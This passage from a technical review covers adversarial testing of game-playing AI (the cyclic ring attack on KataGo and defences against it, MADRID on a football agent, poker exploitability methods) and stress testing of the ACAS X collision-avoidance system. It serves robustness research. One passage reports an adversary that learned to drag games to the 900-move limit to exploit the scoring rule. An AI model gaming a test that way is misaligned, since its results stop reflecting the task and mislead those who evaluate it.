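Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different exploit. This adversary used 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute, although it played less than 2 percent as many games. Its later training games were expensive because KataGo was searching heavily in them. The adversary made 600 visits per move in all of the following tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games won by the adversary |
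|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 | Original | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | Original | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| 10 million | Original | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The test at that setting had only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Even 58 percent is far above the win rate of a beginner, who should hardly ever beat KataGo.

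In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent captures the group by occupying all of them. A cyclic group forms a ring with enemy stones inside.

The adversary starts by placing a small cluster of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, which creates the ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and fills in its liberties. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the adversary placed the cluster at move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. The usual remedy is to capture the cluster inside the ring first.

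For most of a game it loses, KataGo's value network gives KataGo more than a 99 percent chance of winning. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues traced the mistake to the ring by making pairs of positions that differed in one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the safety of every group and the best next moves were the same. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. A few channels in the 26th layer of the network also responded differently to complete and broken rings.

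Wu has suggested that the network uses a local procedure to judge whether a group is safe, and that this procedure works on ordinary groups but fails on ring-shaped ones. Rings are very rare in normal play, so self-play gave the network few chances to correct the error. The same difficulty appears in MuZero's learned models, where He and colleagues found that predictions were worst for action sequences the agent seldom chose.

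### What search could and could not fix

In the cyclic attack, nearly every position in KataGo's search tree contains the same ring, and the value network overrates all of these positions, so averaging over them does not cancel its mistakes. The search corrects the estimate only when it follows a line of play to the capture or close to it.

More visits do help KataGo get that far. The researchers took ten positions, all from games against an earlier version of the adversary, in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. KataGo chose a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

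The fully trained adversary had learned to set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier version's wins. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and let it search each with a billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

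The adversary's own search mattered much less. Against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and using more than 600 did not help and may have made it slightly worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that its strategy does not depend on looking further ahead. Its network learned the strategy over a million training games.

A-MCTS-S's assumption that KataGo does not search probably contributes too, because additional visits only refine a plan against a weaker opponent than the real one. The passing adversary provides some evidence for this. Against KataGo at 8 visits, giving the adversary more search did not raise its win rate, while switching to the more accurate A-MCTS-R raised it from 15 to 88 percent.

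A rough simulation of the target's search can recover part of the benefit. The cyclic adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those losses it had held a winning position before making a mistake. When the researchers replayed these positions with A-MCTS-R, simulating KataGo with only 10 visits was enough to find the right move in two of them. A third needed 100 simulated visits, and the last two needed 10,000 and 100,000. A tester with a slow target might therefore start with a simulation that uses few visits and run the target itself only in the positions that matter most.

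A tester who had stopped the training run halfway would have concluded that search made KataGo safe. After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by luring it into building a large group with few liberties, but it won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary switched to the ring attack at around 270 million steps and still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million.

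### An adversary that loses to beginners

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put it on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have made much difference.

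The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary were simply better at Go than KataGo, it would beat the amateurs too, so these results are evidence that it wins by exploiting a specific weakness. They also show that a tester does not need a searcher as capable as the target, and that a system's average level of play is a poor guide to its worst case.

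Some of what the adversaries learned was specific to a single network. As the passing adversary trained against the strongest KataGo network, its win rate against an older and weaker one fell to about 22 percent. The cyclic weakness is much more widespread. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program at the settings used. The adversary's search, A-MCTS-S, also still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

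People transferred the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records. Without computer help, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on the same server, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the project. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional could expect to beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against more programs, including the closed-source FineArt. A tester who cannot query a system may therefore be able to find a failure in a similar open one, work out the principle, and try the attack by hand.

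### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Once a tester can find failures, the obvious next step is to train the target on them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied two ways of doing this, as well as a different kind of network. They tested each defence by training new adversaries against the defended program, because new adversaries are much harder to withstand than an attack the program has already seen.

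KataGo's developers built the first defence. Since December 2022, they have started some of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way, at first 0.08 percent of games and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 6 percent of its games against KataGo without search and none of 400 against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

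Tseng and colleagues went on to attack newer networks. They trained a cyclic adversary against the December 2023 network and also found an unrelated exploit against it, the gift attack. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life.

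KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. Another 293 GPU-days of training then produced an adversary that builds larger, oblong rings, and it won 75 percent of its games.

For the second defence, the researchers automated this exchange over nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo on 82 percent self-play and 18 percent games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the updated KataGo. With at least 16 visits, the final network beat every adversary it had trained against. It still lost to a ninth adversary and, at lower search settings, to two others trained separately as a check.

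The third defence tested whether convolutional networks cause the weakness. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs whose designs are public all use these networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The original adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against this program at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Convolution alone therefore can't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

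The new adversaries all used 600 visits per move. Their compute shares include the cost of any earlier adversary from which training started:

| Defended program | Its visits per move | Adversary's share of the program's training compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
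| KataGo, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds (separate adversary) | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

By the same accounting, the original attack used 10 percent of KataGo's training compute rather than 14, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of that compute. The figure for the vision transformer is so large because that program had only 563 GPU-days of training, a fraction of what the original adversary had already used. The retraining took about 410 GPU-days.

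The defences did make attacks harder. No new adversary matched the original's 97 percent win rate at 4,096 visits, and search became a better protection. The separate adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits against the nine-round network won only 4 percent at 4,096, and the other adversary's win rate fell from 91 to 5 percent. The rings that beat the December 2023 network almost always had the same shape inside, which suggests that training had stopped some of the variants from working. But in becoming more resistant, the nine-round network lost general strength. The original KataGo network beat it in 66 percent of games when both made 4,096 visits.

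A person could easily avoid the failures that remained. Someone who has learned to deal with one ring can deal with nearly all of them, whereas KataGo seems to learn each variety separately. If so, it would need examples of a great many varieties, and finding them takes most of the compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the defender. Finding failures with less compute would therefore help the defender as well.

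Adversaries also find weaknesses in the test itself. While training for the gift attack, the adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. At one stage, 59 percent of games ended this way. Counting such games as losses reduced the share to 22 percent, and a harsher penalty cut it to zero.

### KataGo's robustness since 2024

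The May 2024 network appears to be the newest version of KataGo for which anyone has published results against a specially trained adversary. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test it. Later networks may have learned to handle rings in general, but the earlier ones give little reason to assume so, because each resisted the known attacks and then lost to a new one.

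*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests another architecture, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the probability of a successful cyclic attack was 24 percent against this network and 70 percent against a purely convolutional one. The mixed network also played better Go. However, both networks were trained on human games, not self-play. The test also used an existing adversary, and KataGo's defended networks did even better against attacks they had been trained on, so the result does not show how the mixed network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

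### Looking for weak positions without training an adversary

Most testers cannot train an adversary for thousands of GPU-days. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a method that needs less compute. It searches for starting positions that a fixed target handles badly. They applied it to TiZero, a program that controls a team in a simulated football game and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster.

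MADRID compares TiZero with a collection of reference policies, most of them weaker. The collection contains 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. For a starting position $\theta$, a reference policy $\pi_R$ and the target $\pi_T$, the score is

$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

$V^{\theta}(A, B)$ is 1 if team A scores first from that position, −1 if team B does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 time steps. The regret is high when the reference policy does better against TiZero than TiZero does against itself. When the reference policy scores first, the regret is 1 if neither team scores with TiZero in its place, and 2 if TiZero concedes first.

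The search keeps an archive with 160 cells for each reference policy, one for each area of the pitch where the ball might start. It fills some cells with random positions and then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a stored position and shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts.
2. It estimates the regret of the new position from four repetitions, because the game involves chance.
3. It finds the cell that matches the ball's new location and stores the position there if the cell is empty or holds a position with lower regret.

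The archive makes the search find many different weaknesses, while a search for the single highest score might keep finding the same one. Altering stored positions also worked better than drawing new random ones for each cell. On random positions, TiZero was stronger than the reference policies, and the average regret was slightly below zero. On the positions in MADRID's archive, the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 percent of the time.

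Many of the weaknesses were easy to describe. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to tackle opponents who moved slowly with the ball. A developer can look up where on the pitch each problem occurs, which is easier than working out a strategy from an adversary's games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends the approach to language models, with prompts in place of starting positions.

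MADRID needs no access to the target's network, but it needs a simulator that can start from any position. Wang and colleagues' adversary had to start from an empty board and play until KataGo made a serious mistake, so an opponent could bring about every failure it found. A position in MADRID's archive might never arise in a real match. MADRID also keeps the highest of many noisy estimates, so some of its regret scores are probably too high.

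The reference policies also limit MADRID, which can detect a mistake only if one of them avoids it. Older versions of the target are convenient references, but they may share its weaknesses. The cyclic attack, for example, also beat older KataGo networks, so a search that relied on those networks for comparison could easily have missed it.

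## Poker programs and AlphaZero: searching when the opponent's cards are hidden

KataGo's adversary could see every stone on the board, so each node of its search tree represented one exact position. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, so many deals fit what the player has seen. The value of a move is an average over those deals, weighted by how likely each one is, and ordinary tree search cannot work out the weights. Poker researchers dealt with this problem before the attack on KataGo because they wanted to know how much a perfect opponent could win from their programs.

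### What a bet reveals about a hidden card

In a game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The higher card wins. If the searcher holds the queen, the opponent has the jack or the king, each with probability 0.5. These two deals form the searcher's information state, which is the set of all histories that fit everything a player has observed. The searcher can't tell the two deals apart, so it has to follow the same policy in both.

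The opponent now bets one chip. Suppose this opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack one time in four. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each card by the probability of a bet with that card, then divides by the total:

$$P(\text{king} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.8$$

The pot holds three chips and calling costs one. Calling wins three chips with probability 0.2 and loses one with probability 0.8, an average loss of 0.2 chips, so the searcher should fold. A searcher that ignored the bet and kept the odds even would calculate an average gain of one chip from calling.

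If the opponent bluffs with the jack half the time, the probability of the king is only two thirds, and calling gains a third of a chip on average. Calling and folding are equally good when the opponent bluffs one time in three. The best move therefore depends on what the opponent would have done with the jack, even if the opponent holds the king. In Go, the value of a position does not depend on how the opponent would have played in some other position.

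When a program looks ahead, its search has to keep one set of statistics for the whole information state and choose one policy for it. Suppose the program instead deals the hidden card at random, searches as if both cards were face up, and averages the results over many deals. It would plan to call against the jack and fold against the king, and so value the situation after the bet at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 chips. A player who can't see the card can't carry out that plan, and the true value is 0, from folding.

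### Exploitability

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. It guarantees each player a certain average result, the game value $v^{*}$. If $b(\pi_T)$ is a best response to the target's policy $\pi_T$, and $u$ is the searcher's average winnings, the target's exploitability is

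$$u(b(\pi_T), \pi_T) - v^{*}$$

In poker $v^{*}$ is zero when the players take turns in the two seats, so exploitability is simply what the best response wins.

Researchers can compute exploitability exactly for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which fixes the size of every bet and has about $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit game allows bets of any size and has about $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many to compute it exactly. Developers therefore ranked no-limit programs by playing them against each other. This is a poor substitute because, according to *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a no-limit program of that name, head-to-head results in the limit game show no discernible relationship to exploitability.

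### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap way to estimate exploitability in the large game. Their method, local best response (LBR), plays ordinary hands of poker against the target and needs to know the target's policy:

1. At the start of a hand, LBR gives equal probability to every pair of cards the target might hold. A full deck has 1,326 pairs, and LBR leaves out those that contain its own cards.
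2. After each action by the target, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the three-card game.
3. On its own turn, it considers a list of possible bets. For each one it calculates how often the target would fold, and how often LBR would win the hand if the target did not.
4. It makes the most profitable bet or call, and folds if none of them is profitable.

For a bet of $a$ chips, the estimated profit is

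$$U(a) = p_f \cdot \text{pot} + (1 - p_f)\left[\,p_w(\text{pot} + a) - (1 - p_w)(c + a)\right]$$

where $p_f$ is the probability that the target folds, $p_w$ the probability that LBR wins if it does not, and $c$ the number of chips LBR must add just to stay in the hand. The formula is a hand-written evaluation function. It assumes that nobody bets again after this move, which is usually false.

For example, against a target that always calls, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if winning is more likely than losing. This earns about 50 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open a hand.) LBR earned only 34 because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed 50 percent, even with more cards to come. It earned 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two of the four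 betting rounds.

They then tested four programs that had entered the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Each one would lose more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand to its worst opponent, while a program that folded every hand would lose 750. Yet in 2016 the top three programs had all beaten one another by less than 24 mbb per hand. Most of the losses came from grouping similar hands together and playing them alike, a shortcut that all four programs used.

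LBR's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. LBR follows the rules and never sees the target's cards, so on average it cannot win more than the best response. A better searcher can raise the bound but can't lower it, apart from the luck of the cards in a finite test. But we learn little about the target from a poor result. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but planned for only a few bet sizes. When limited to those sizes, LBR lost 536 mbb per hand, although an exact best response would have won 90. LBR won 2,403 when it could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds.

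### Replacing the hand-written evaluation

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, kept LBR's exact beliefs but replaced its one-step look-ahead with MCTS and its poker formula with a neural network. Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR (information-set Monte Carlo tree search best response), can therefore play games other than poker. Each simulated run goes as follows:

1. The algorithm uses the target's policy to calculate the exact probability of every history in the current information state, and draws one history at random according to these probabilities. In poker, this deals the target a hand.
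2. It moves down the tree. On the searcher's turns it selects actions much as AlphaZero does, from statistics stored for the information state, so the choice can't depend on the hand it has just dealt. On the target's turns it asks the target's policy what to do with that hand.
3. When it reaches a new information state or the end of the game, it finishes the run as AlphaZero does, by evaluating the state and updating the statistics on the path back.

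The network also learns the way AlphaZero's does, but its input includes only the information available to the searcher, so its values are averages over the possible hidden cards.

An older version of MCTS for hidden information skipped the belief calculation in the first step. It could beat weak opponents, but even with unlimited runs it would not converge on the best response.

Timbers and colleagues first tried ISMCTS-BR on targets whose exploitability was already known. This table gives results for three simple targets in limit hold'em, in mbb per hand, added up over the two seats:

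| Target | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

LBR did slightly better against the target that always calls, which never bets, as LBR assumes. Against random play, where that assumption is wrong, LBR found only 65 percent of the available winnings, compared with 90 percent for ISMCTS-BR.

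Stopping an equilibrium-finding algorithm after ten iterations produced harder targets that were reasonable but still exploitable. Against them, ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9 and 99.9 percent of the exact exploitability in three small versions of the bidding game Goofspiel and on four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard.

The time ISMCTS-BR took to learn also showed how hard a weakness was to find. In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, a policy that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a policy from an equilibrium solver stopped after seven iterations has an exploitability of 1.01. Although the two are almost equally exploitable, ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to exploit the second.

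### Slumbot: the learned searcher against the hand-tuned one

Slumbot finished second in the 2016 competition and was one of the programs that Lisý and Bowling had tested. Timbers and colleagues ran ISMCTS-BR against a reconstruction of it, made with help from its author:

| Searcher | Bets it could make | Rounds in which it could bet | Winnings (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBR | None (fold or call only) | None | 522 |
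| LBR | 56 sizes | All four | 763 |
| ISMCTS-BR | Size of the pot, or everything | All four | 1,259 |
| LBR | 56 sizes | Last two | 3,763 |
| LBR | Size of the pot, or everything | Last two | 4,020 |

ISMCTS-BR won more than LBR when neither had special instructions. But when people who understood LBR's weakness instructed it to wait for two rounds, its winnings increased several times over. ISMCTS-BR could also have waited, since it could call in the early rounds and had the same bets available later. If the reconstruction plays like the original, ISMCTS-BR won less than a third of what it could have won with those bets.

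The network had all the information it needed to do better, so its training probably caused the shortfall. A tester who knows the system well should therefore try a few hand-written strategies alongside the learned search and report the highest result.

### Two AlphaZero agents in Go

Timbers and colleagues also tested two AlphaZero-style Go programs. One learned to predict the final result of a game, as in the original design. The other, TD25, learned from value estimates 25 steps later in the game. Go has no hidden information, so the belief calculation is unnecessary and ISMCTS-BR becomes ordinary MCTS against a fixed opponent. Both targets searched with 800 simulations per move, but the searcher predicted their replies from their policy networks alone. KataGo's adversary used the same shortcut.

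TD25 won about 77 percent of its games against the original design. But the searcher beat TD25 in about 40 percent of games and the original design in about 20 percent. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the original design is less exploitable, and warn that a developer who looked only at the head-to-head result would miss this.

That conclusion needs some caution, because both results are weak lower bounds on how often a best response would win. A copy of either program would win half its games against that program if the two took turns playing black, so the best response must win at least 50 percent. A searcher that wins 20 or 40 percent has not yet shown that the target is exploitable. The gap between the two results may reflect how quickly the searcher learned as much as how weak the targets are.

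A more informative result came from a curriculum in which the searcher trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. The paper's text gives a win rate of around 90 percent without saying how much the target was searching. Wang and colleagues, citing the paper's graph of the curriculum, give 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent at 800 simulations. The two accounts agree if the 90 percent in the text refers to the early stages. The 65 percent is the figure to compare with the earlier 20 and 40 percent, and it shows a weakness because a copy of AlphaZero would score only 50 percent against it. Wang and colleagues estimate that this AlphaZero, at 800 simulations, plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

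### When the target's policy is not available

LBR and ISMCTS-BR both require the probability that the target would take an action with each hand it might hold. Some targets return only a single move, not probabilities. A tester who can run a copy of such a program can estimate the probabilities by dealing it each hand repeatedly and counting its moves, but this takes many queries. With 100 repetitions for each of 1,326 hands, one belief update takes 132,600 queries.

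The counts are also imprecise. In the three-card game, the searcher should call only if the opponent bluffs with the jack more than a third of the time. If the true rate is a quarter, an estimate from ten queries will exceed a third about 22 percent of the time and lead to a losing call. With 100 queries, this happens about 3 percent of the time.

Rare actions are a worse problem. If the target makes a certain bet with a certain hand only 1 percent of the time, 100 queries will miss it in 37 percent of cases. The update then multiplies that hand's probability by zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A tester can avoid this by giving every action a small minimum probability.

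Another option is to train a network to imitate the target and search against the imitation. This also helps when the target is slow. But the imitation, like MuZero's learned model, is likely to be least accurate in the unusual situations where failures occur.

Timbers and colleagues point out that the lower bound remains valid despite these approximations. A searcher with wrong beliefs plays worse, but the amount it wins from the real target is still an amount that an opponent can win. The final test must use the real target and must not leak information to the searcher. When Lisý and Bowling estimated a program's policy from ten samples, they drew a fresh sample for the move it actually made, so that LBR could not learn the move from the estimate.

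A tester can also work without explicit beliefs about the hidden cards. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of benchmarks for poker programs, includes a method that trains an agent by playing it repeatedly against the target. The hidden cards are then treated as part of the environment's randomness. The agent needs only an opponent, but it has to learn from experience what it could otherwise have calculated with Bayes' rule.

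### Games with too many hidden states to list

ISMCTS-BR calculates a probability for every possible hidden state, which is easy for 1,326 poker hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. An information state in this game often contains a million positions and can contain a billion. Programs that use search have now reached superhuman strength in both games without considering every possibility.

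Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, present Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess. It lists all the positions that fit what it has seen, usually up to a million, but draws at most a few hundred of them for each search. It builds a game tree from these, then alternates between computing an approximate equilibrium for the tree and expanding the promising parts until time runs out. Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human.

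The program used the evaluation function from Stockfish, an ordinary chess program designed for games in which both players can see the board. Zhang and Sandholm also tested a weakened version that used a simple count of pieces and visible squares instead, and the full version scored 82 percent against it. But the weakened version scored 55 percent against the best earlier program, so the search contributed a good deal by itself.

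Earlier poker programs had to consider every deal that either player might think possible, or might think the other player thinks possible. Two-player hold'em has at most 1.6 million such deals, while Fog of War chess can have $10^{18}$ such positions. Obscuro leaves out positions that matter only after several layers of reasoning about what the other player thinks, which usually works but isn't guaranteed to.

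A tester with a fixed target can skip the regress, because the target's policy already includes any inferences it makes about the searcher. Only the searcher's own information state matters, and in this game it can contain up to a billion positions. Obscuro samples these positions uniformly, but Zhang and Sandholm suggest using a model of the opponent instead. A tester could use the target itself as that model.

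Stratego has too many possible positions even to list. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a belief network for their program, Ataraxos. The network uses the visible game to predict the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, producing a complete arrangement. Before each move, Ataraxos samples a set of arrangements, plays out each candidate move for up to 40 turns using its own policy for both sides, and averages the network's estimates of the resulting positions. It then shifts its policy toward the moves that did well. A search of 1,000 rollouts took about 1.26 seconds.

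Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars, partly because the simulator runs millions of steps per second.

The belief network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it predicts how a player like Ataraxos would have set up the pieces. A tester would want to train it on the target's games instead, which is possible for anyone who can run the target and record its hidden pieces. Replacing the exact beliefs in ISMCTS-BR with such a network would extend the method to much larger games, and its results would still be lower bounds. This use has not been tested, because both 2025 programs are designed to play well against any opponent.

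Grouping hidden states is a third way to reduce their number. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) learns the groups from data. In the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, where up to 625 information states are possible at once, five groups were enough to model the game perfectly. The poker programs that LBR beat heavily also relied on groups, so a tester should check that a grouping has not merged states that call for different moves.

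Some large games may not need search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a policy for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using four graphics processors for seven days (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The policy beat the two strongest human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. A tester with a simulator as fast as theirs could train a searcher the same way, by playing repeatedly against the target.

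Matches against people remain weak evidence about a program's worst case. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and received a bonus for every win. This made the match a harder test than an ordinary one, but it lasted only 20 games, and professionals used KataGo for years without discovering its weakness with rings of stones.

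## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching a simulator that hides its state

The engineers who tested ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, had prototypes as a sealed program that took in sensor readings and returned advice for the pilot. They could not list the possible contents of its memory and give each one a probability, as a poker searcher can with an opponent's possible hands. But the program always ended up in the same state if it started in the same state and received the same inputs. The engineers could therefore return to any situation by replaying the run that led to it, without knowing what was in the program's memory.

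Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced this method, adaptive stress testing, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues described it more fully in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020).

### ACAS X and its predecessor

Large airliners carry an older system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS follows hand-written rules, which cause many needless alerts in crowded airspace.

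ACAS X gives the same kinds of advice but looks it up in a table. The table lists a cost for each advisory in each situation (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The designers calculated these costs from a Markov decision process by working backwards from the moment of collision. The process assigns a high cost to a collision and a low cost to issuing or reversing an advisory.

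The table uses the previous advisory as well as the heights and vertical speeds of the aircraft. ACAS X must also use a series of past measurements to estimate how the other aircraft is moving. Two encounters with the aircraft in identical positions can therefore produce different advice, and a searcher given only the positions could not distinguish them.

RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. In 2026 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended requiring ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS and retrofitting it to existing ones (AIN, 2026). Lee and colleagues tested earlier prototypes, so the failures they found may not occur in the final version.

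### Near collisions and the most likely failure

The tests looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions are actual collisions.

Lee and colleagues used a model of how pilots normally fly to search for the most likely near collision. Finding just any near collision would not be very informative, because almost any system fails if the other aircraft behaves wildly enough. They give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no driver could avoid.

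Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out another benefit in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*: the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of each other failure. It does not limit their combined probability, since a thousand failing runs with a probability of one in a million each add up to one in a thousand. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure overall, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a failure that is only the most likely of its kind.

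The simulator runs for at most 50 one-second steps. Each aircraft has its own copy of ACAS X and a simulated pilot. For two-aircraft encounters, a statistical model built from US radar data supplies realistic starting positions that are likely to lead to a near collision. The same model randomly draws the pilots' intended manoeuvres, which are the disturbances the searcher can influence.

When ACAS X issues its first advisory, the pilot continues as before for five seconds and then follows it exactly. If the advisory changes, the pilot takes three seconds to respond. The advisory controls only the climb or descent, so turns and changes of speed remain random.

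### Scoring a run

Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the simulator and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ the likelihood of that disturbance according to the model. The searcher wants to maximise the product of these likelihoods over a whole run, on condition that the run ends in a near collision. MCTS adds up rewards and has no way to impose a condition, so Lee and colleagues rewrote the problem in three steps:

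1. They replaced each likelihood with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The run with the highest product also has the highest sum.
2. They replaced the condition with a bonus $R_E$ for ending in a near collision.
3. They subtracted the miss distance $d$ from the score of any run that ended safely.

The reward at each step is then

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a near collision} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended safely} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{if the run is still going} \end{cases}$$

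Here are two short runs with three disturbances each, scored with $R_E = 0$, distances in feet and natural logarithms. For simplicity, the likelihoods are ordinary probabilities:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the disturbances | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 |
| Probability of the run | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Sum of the logarithms | −2.3 | −6.9 |
| Outcome | Miss by 600 feet | Near collision |
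| Final reward | −600 | 0 |
| Total score | −602.3 | −6.9 |

Run B scores far higher even though it is a hundred times less likely. If the searcher later finds a failing run with a probability of 0.01, that run scores −4.6 and replaces B as the best result. The reward does not depend on how severe a failure is, so after the first failure the searcher can improve its result only by finding a more likely failure.

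The bonus has to be large enough for failing runs to outscore safe ones. If one aircraft passes 110 feet directly above the other, just outside the definition of a near collision, the safe run loses 110 points for distance. A failing run of 50 steps would lose about 115 points more than the safe run for its disturbances if each were ten times less likely, because $50 \times \ln 10$ is about 115. With $R_E = 0$, the searcher would then return the safe run as its best result. The unit of distance also matters, since the safe run would lose only 0.02 points for the same miss if the tester measured it in miles.

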